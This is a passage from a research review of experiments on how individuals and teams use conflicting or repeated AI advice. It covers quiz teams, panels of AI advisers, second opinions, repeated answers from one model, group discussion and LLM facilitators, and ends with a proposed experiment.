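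In all 11 recorded cases of over-reliance, where a team gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one, the two AIs disagreed. In eight of these cases, both AIs were wrong but gave different answers.

That zero is weak evidence that teams could resist a shared mistake. The table does not show how often the AIs agreed on a wrong answer when the team was right. This happened at most 54 times (the 62 cases minus the eight in which the AIs disagreed), and possibly far fewer. Even zero out of 54 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

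### One AI on the team's side

Teams did worst when one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one. Gor and colleagues counted 31 such cases, and teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of them (64.5%). They kept it in 17 of the 21 cases where they were confident in their first answer (81.0%) and in 3 of the 10 where they were unsure. When neither AI shared the team's wrong answer, teams kept it in about 2% of 967 cases.

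These 20 cases make up about half of the 39 in which a team failed to use an available right answer. The percentages are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 47% to 79% for all teams and 60% to 92% for confident ones. Both intervals would be wider if they accounted for there being only nine teams. The paper also counts an AI as having the right answer if that answer appears anywhere in the AI's output, including the explanation, so the other AI may not always have proposed it as its guess.

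#### Confirmation bias or a two-to-one vote

Gor and colleagues attribute the failure to confirmation bias. But a team in this position has two votes for its answer, its own and one AI's, against one for the alternative. Keeping the answer could be a sensible policy that sometimes fails. The 31 cases include only the failures, so to judge the policy we also need the cases where the two-to-one majority was right.

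In the same table, teams had the right first answer in 245 cases where the AIs disagreed. In at most 62 of those, neither AI supported the team's answer, so in at least 183, one AI agreed with the team and the other did not.

| First answer, with one AI for it and one against | Cases | Team kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | at least 183 | all but 3 |
| Wrong, with the right answer available | 31 | 20 |

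The two-to-one majority was therefore right in at least 183 of 214 cases, or 86%. If it was right in exactly 183, and the 11 teams that dropped a wrong answer all switched to the right one, the teams were right in about 191 cases (89%), slightly more than if they had always followed the majority.

The vote was also most reliable for the teams that relied on it most. When one AI agreed with a confident team, the team was right in at least 178 cases and wrong in 21. Unsure teams with the same support were right in only five to 11 cases and wrong in ten, so the support was weak evidence that their answer was correct. These teams usually gave up their wrong answers.

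An AI's support should make a large difference to a confident team. When neither AI gave the team's answer, a confident team was right in 56 of the 213 cases where somebody had the right answer, or 26%. When one AI agreed with the team and the other disagreed, the figure was at least 89%. These are observed frequencies, so they already include the effect of any mistakes that people and AIs share.

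None of this rules out confirmation bias, because the players did not know these frequencies and a team that stubbornly defended every first answer would have done almost as well. Confident teams did respond at least somewhat to the evidence, since they gave up four of 21 wrong answers but only three of at least 178 right ones. The team that trusted System 1's citation overturned a two-to-one majority in this way.

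Players who did not know the answer picked the right AI 83.3% of the time, while the teams in these 31 cases moved away from the wrong answer only 35% of the time. Having already committed to an answer may explain part of the gap. But a team and an AI had both given the same wrong answer to these questions, so the questions were probably more misleading than most. A better test would show the same AI answers and explanations to teams that had already answered and teams that had not.

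Gor and colleagues add that high-skill teams were particularly susceptible. But the nine teams averaged fewer than four of the 31 cases each, which is too few to establish a difference between strong and weak teams.

### Panels of three and five

Tsuchiya and Baba studied larger groups of AI advisers. Of their 348 participants, 260 took part in a comparison of panels of one, three and five AIs. The other 88 saw three AIs with human names and faces, which did not significantly change accuracy. Each participant made 50 predictions about one of three things: people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend within two years, or whether speed daters would want to meet their partner again.

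The advisers were decision trees, not language models. Decision trees reach a prediction through a series of simple rules, and GPT-4o turned the reasons for their predictions into readable explanations. All the trees for a task were trained on the same 500 cases and had the same 70% accuracy.

On the income task, people with three AIs were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one, a difference of about one and a half predictions out of 50. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three AIs and 64% with one. Accuracy on the reoffending task did not differ significantly with the number of AIs, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

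If the trees' errors had been independent, a majority vote of three trees would have been right 78.4% of the time, and a majority vote of five 83.7%. Participants were less accurate than both figures. Trees that learn from the same data tend to share errors, which limits how accurate a majority can be, and participants did not always follow the majority.

#### Unanimous and split panels

The next table covers predictions on which a participant's first answer differed from the majority of a three-AI panel.

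| Task and panel | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Income, unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income, two to one | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending, unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending, two to one | 31% | 75% |
| Dating, unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Dating, two to one | 37% | 65% |

People were more likely to accept advice, right or wrong, when the AIs were unanimous. On the income task, they gave up about four in five of their right answers when all three AIs were wrong. The tournament teams never gave up a right answer when their two AIs agreed on a wrong one, but they were experienced players and may have faced this situation only a few times.

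Because each question had two possible answers, anyone who disagreed with a two-to-one majority agreed with the third AI. People with this support kept more of their right answers and more of their wrong ones, much as teams did in the tournament when one AI agreed with them. But Tsuchiya and Baba did not control which cases the AIs disagreed on, so those cases may also have been harder or less clear.

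Advice from panels of five AIs improved accuracy on all three tasks when the AIs split four to one. It did not significantly improve accuracy when they split three to two, and people became less confident on the income and reoffending tasks.

A close vote is weaker evidence than a team might expect from the number of voters. If advisers are equally accurate and make independent errors, opposing votes cancel out and only the margin matters. When each adviser is right 70% of the time, a three-to-two majority is right no more often than a single adviser. A four-to-one majority is right 93% of the time, the same as a unanimous panel of three.

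Participants gave close votes less weight than a single AI's answer. On the income task, they switched to a single AI's answer in 54% of disagreements, to a two-to-one majority in 44% and to a three-to-two majority in 30%. The order was the same on the other two tasks. Their caution about close votes may have been sensible, since AIs are likely to split on hard cases, where each is right less often than usual. But some participants said the disagreement had simply confused them.

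### Second opinions

Earlier experiments had suggested that a second opinion can change how people use AI without making them more accurate. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave a recommendation on every review and was right on 15. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's judgment. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations but rejected more of its right ones, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

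A second experiment, with 516 people, labelled some of the second opinions as coming from another AI, although they all came from crowd workers. The label made no significant difference to how people relied on the first AI, which suggests that they responded to the content of the opinions and cared little about their supposed source. In two of the four groups with second opinions, people were less accurate than those who saw only the first AI's recommendation.

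The quality of the second opinions helps explain this. Lu and colleagues selected the opinions by how often they agreed with the AI, and in one group the opinions agreed on only 30% of the reviews, or about six of 20. The AI was wrong on five reviews, so at least nine of the roughly 14 disagreements were on reviews it had judged correctly. A more accurate second adviser would have disagreed with fewer of the AI's correct judgments.

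In a third experiment, 336 people could request a second opinion. In the group where second opinions usually agreed with the AI, people who requested one accepted fewer wrong recommendations than similar people without that option, and they did not reject more right ones. But participants chose whether to ask, so the requests may not have caused the whole difference.

### Several answers from one model

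People can also ask the same AI again and count each answer as a vote. A language model generates its words partly at random, so its answer may change from one attempt to the next.

In a 2024 experiment, 252 people read one, two or three passages about which European country had the most Nobel laureates in science. All the passages were presented as the work of one AI assistant. Some gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others said Germany. Among people whose first answer differed from the passages, 54 of 57 changed it when every passage gave the same answer. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 followed the majority. Those 38 included 11 of the 16 people who had started with the right answer and saw a wrong majority.

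Consistent answers can look like independent confirmation. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, had each of 19 people read a single GPT-4 response to a question and, separately, two sets of ten responses. They found no significant differences in measures such as trust, but some participants said in interviews that similar responses made the model seem reliable. For one question, a puzzle about which of three women had an elder brother, eight of the ten responses in the paper's example began by naming Keira, who could not have one because she was the oldest in her family.

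Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model's consistent answers are wrong. GPT-4.1 answered difficult four-option science questions 50 times each. On 77% of the questions, at least four fifths of its answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. Agreement was a more reliable sign of correctness in a smaller model that reasoned step by step, where the majority answer was wrong 28% of the time at the same level of agreement.

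Repeated answers from one model all come from the same training, unlike answers from two separate systems. If a model has a 90% chance of giving a particular wrong answer to a question, it will give that answer nine times in ten attempts on average. More attempts only make it more certain that the model's most likely answer will get the most votes. They show how consistently the model gives that answer, so they are closer to a measure of confidence than to a second opinion. Two separate systems can have learned different things, though Ding found some evidence that GPT and Claude models also share confident mistakes.

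Users may not know whether matching answers come from independent systems. For bonus questions, two of the eight systems in the tournament each made a single call to GPT-4o-mini, with different instructions. Players knew the systems only by nickname, so a team that drafted both could have mistaken matching answers from one model for agreement between two independent teammates.

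## What discussion within the human team changes

Most experiments on AI advice test one person at a time. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants, for example, each worked alone with a panel of AIs, while the quiz players decided in teams of up to three. Results from individuals may not carry over to such teams, because teammates bring extra knowledge but can also talk each other out of using it.

### What a team can gain and lose

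Suppose each of three players knows which AI is right in 30% of conflicts, their knowledge is independent, and a player who doesn't know flips a coin. A lone player is right 65% of the time. At least one of the three knows the answer in 66% of conflicts (1 − 0.7³), so a team that always follows a player who knows, and flips a coin when nobody does, is right 83% of the time. If the team follows a player who knows only half the time and otherwise picks at random, it is right 66% of the time, hardly better than a lone player.

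Teammates also need to know different things. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), which tested people on cancer diagnosis, committees diagnosed cases more accurately than individuals in every condition. Shared errors reduced the committees' accuracy least in the condition where members had used AI on the first 15 cases and then worked without it.

Discussion may help most when one person tends to be right where another is unsure. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025), medical students answered exam-style questions alone, discussed them either in groups of three or with GPT-4 Turbo, and then answered again. In both settings, discussion raised the accuracy of both stronger and weaker participants. When pairs of language models discussed questions, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 71.9% to 78.0%,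 but the stronger model's fell from 80.3% to 77.7%. The settings used different questions, so the presence of people may not explain the contrast.

Groups also have well-known weaknesses, which Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) review in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*. People may put in less effort when others share the work, or keep quiet because they dislike speaking up. Groups tend to discuss facts everyone knows more than facts only one member knows. A few talkative members can dominate, and the team may then adopt the answer of its most forceful member instead of its best-informed one.

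### Groups and individuals with the same AI advice

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with individuals. Online workers read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They all saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several American states have used to assess this risk. After practice cases with feedback, 93 people each judged six defendants alone, while 92 groups discussed each of their six in a chatroom until everyone agreed.

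The last column of the table comes from a simple model in which each group member follows COMPAS as often as a lone person did, independently of the others. In the model, groups of three take a majority vote, and pairs that disagree go with COMPAS. The experiment had 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, mostly because some members dropped out or stopped responding.

| | Individuals | Groups | Simple model of groups |
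|---|---|---|---|
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% | 77% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% | 65% |
| Decisions right | 55.3% | 57.8% | 59% |

Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the small difference in accuracy between them could easily be due to chance. Groups were also no better at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones. They accepted right predictions 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 10 points for individuals.

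The model comes close to the groups' results without any persuasion or exchange of knowledge. Groups may therefore have relied more on the AI just because they had to agree and used its prediction to settle disputes. The chat logs contain examples of this, such as "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". The model's close fit doesn't prove this explanation, since members' views were probably not independent. Two conflicting AIs can't break a tie this way, so the extra reliance seen with one AI may not occur when a team has two.

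Discussion seemed to help people reject bad advice more confidently. When groups correctly overruled COMPAS, members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for people who decided alone. In one chat, a member objected that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others came to agree.

The experiment also offers a limited test of whether groups dilute responsibility. After correct decisions, group members gave themselves less credit and the AI more than individuals did, even after adjusting for the number of parties sharing the credit. After wrong decisions, group members and individuals did not differ significantly in how much they blamed themselves or the AI.

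These participants were strangers without expertise, and the task was hard enough that people in a pilot study were right only 47.5% of the time without AI. The random assignment was also imperfect, because 22 of the 93 individuals had been assigned to groups that failed to form.

In a newer field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, professionals from one company developed product ideas. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI raised the performance of people working alone to about the level of teams, but teams with AI did not differ significantly from teams without it. AI may therefore replace some of what a teammate contributes, though generating ideas is quite different from choosing between two answers.

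### A devil's advocate in the chat

Groups that accept too much AI advice could have someone argue against it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, with 350 people in 120 groups. Members first predicted alone whether a defendant would reoffend, then saw an AI's prediction, discussed it, and voted. In four of the five conditions, GPT-3.5 joined the discussion as a devil's advocate. Depending on the condition, it challenged the AI's prediction or the group's majority view, and it objected once at the start or kept replying to members.

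Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that kept arguing against the AI significantly improved accuracy over groups without one. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly six or seven percentage points if groups were right about 60% of the time. The evidence is weak, because the 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.269 and the result would not be significant after correcting for testing four versions. None of the versions significantly reduced reliance on wrong predictions, which they were designed to do.

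Groups with the persistent critic talked more and were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lower than members in any other condition. They also found their teammates' information less useful than members of groups without a devil's advocate did. A team may therefore fail to notice that its decisions have improved. The persistence itself did not seem to bother members, who rated critics that kept replying as better and more collaborative than critics that spoke only once.

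Disagreement from a second AI is more informative than objections from this kind of critic. The devil's advocate objected to every prediction, right or wrong, so an objection was no evidence of a mistake. Two AIs that answer independently disagree more often when one of them is wrong.

### Knowledge that only one member has

Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study how groups share information. Each member gets only some of the facts, and the group can find the best option only by combining them. Two recent experiments added a language model to facilitate the discussion, without giving it the answer. They show how easily a group can miss something that one member knows, though they don't test how groups use AI answers.

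Alsobay and colleagues had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member's own facts favoured the same wrong city. Some groups had no help, while others got a one-off reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds. GPT-4o led groups to share more information, mainly by getting the least active members to take part more. But neither the human nor the AI facilitator significantly improved the final decision.

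Córdova and colleagues got a better result with 138 groups of three, which had to pick the best of three job candidates. GPT-5 facilitated the discussion in 92 of the groups. It summarised what had been said, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when a group agreed too quickly, but only when it judged that a message would help. All three members chose the right candidate in 52 of these 92 groups (56.5%), compared with 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%). Whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or privately to each member made no difference to accuracy.

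Several differences could explain why only one of the experiments found a benefit. GPT-5 is a stronger model, and it controlled when it spoke. The hiring task was also easier in one respect, because each member's facts favoured a different candidate and no wrong option started with a majority.

Part of the gain may also come from more agreement rather than better judgment. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as right only if all three members chose the right candidate, so a group with only two correct members counted as a failure. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous.

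Even with a shared facilitator, group members left most of their private knowledge unsaid. Together they held six private facts about the right candidate. Groups without a facilitator mentioned 1.7 of these facts on average, and groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3.

The quiz teams may have faced a similar problem. Everyone on a team could see the AIs' answers and explanations, but only one player might half-remember a fact that ruled out an answer. If teams talk mostly about what is on the screen, that fact may never come up. But the players were competing together and had good reason to speak, so they may have shared more than strangers in a chatroom would.

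### Right answers that nobody gave at first

Gor and colleagues report that teams reached the right answer "in 5.5% of cases where neither humans nor AI were initially right". This could mean 5.5% of all questions, or 5.5% of the 18.8% on which no initial answer was right. The second reading would amount to about 1% of all questions.

The paper's other figures are compatible with teams finding new right answers on 5.5% of questions, but not with 1%. Teams' final accuracy was half a percentage point higher than the share of questions on which at least one team member or AI had started with the right answer, so teams must have found new right answers slightly more often than they passed over available ones. The cue table alone has 46 decisions in which a team passed over a right answer, or about 3% of the reported 1,440. New right answers must therefore account for at least 3.7% of questions.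 If the figure is 5.5%, teams solved 29% of the questions on which no team member or AI had started with the right answer.

Discussion may not have produced all of these answers. The researchers recorded only the team's agreed first answer, so a player may have had the right one from the start and spoken up again after seeing that the AIs disagreed with the team. Other answers may have come from an AI's explanation.

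Some of the 5.5% probably also comes from differences in how team and AI answers were marked. The new right answers, together with the right first answers that teams kept when both AIs were wrong, make up about 8.5% of questions. None of these should match an AI's answer, yet only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AIs' answers. If the figures cover the same questions, judges must sometimes have accepted an answer from a team that the automatic marking tool had rejected from an AI.

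### The missing comparison with lone players

The tournament can't show how much discussion helped, because nobody answered the bonus questions alone with the same AI advice. Players did answer tossups individually, but those were different questions, without AI answers and explanations to compare.

To isolate the effect of discussion, researchers could give the same questions and saved AI answers to players working alone and in teams of three. Every player would write down a private answer before and after seeing the AI answers. The teams would then discuss the question and agree on a final answer, while the lone players would spend the same time reconsidering theirs. The private answers would show whether a teammate already knew the right answer, and the lone players' final answers would show how much reconsidering helps without discussion.

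The researchers could also take a majority vote among three lone players. If this vote were as accurate as a real team, the team's advantage would come from having three people, not from their conversation. If real teams did worse than the vote, they would be losing knowledge through discussion that the players had.

Existing experiments have used parts of this design. The devil's advocate study recorded members' private predictions before they saw the AI's, but had no participants who worked alone. Sheffer and colleagues compared 30 students who discussed questions in threes with 30 who did not discuss them, but neither group had AI advice. Researchers could also test whether teammates should consult AI separately or together. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) compared teams that shared one point of access to ChatGPT with teams in which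 each member had their own.

The experiment would need many more teams than the tournament's nine. If discussion raised the share of right choices between conflicting AIs from 75% to 85%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 250 such choices in each condition. That assumes every choice is independent. If each team made 25 choices with a correlation of 0.05 between them, each condition would need about 540 choices, or 22 teams. Forming 22 three-person votes from lone players would take another 66 people.
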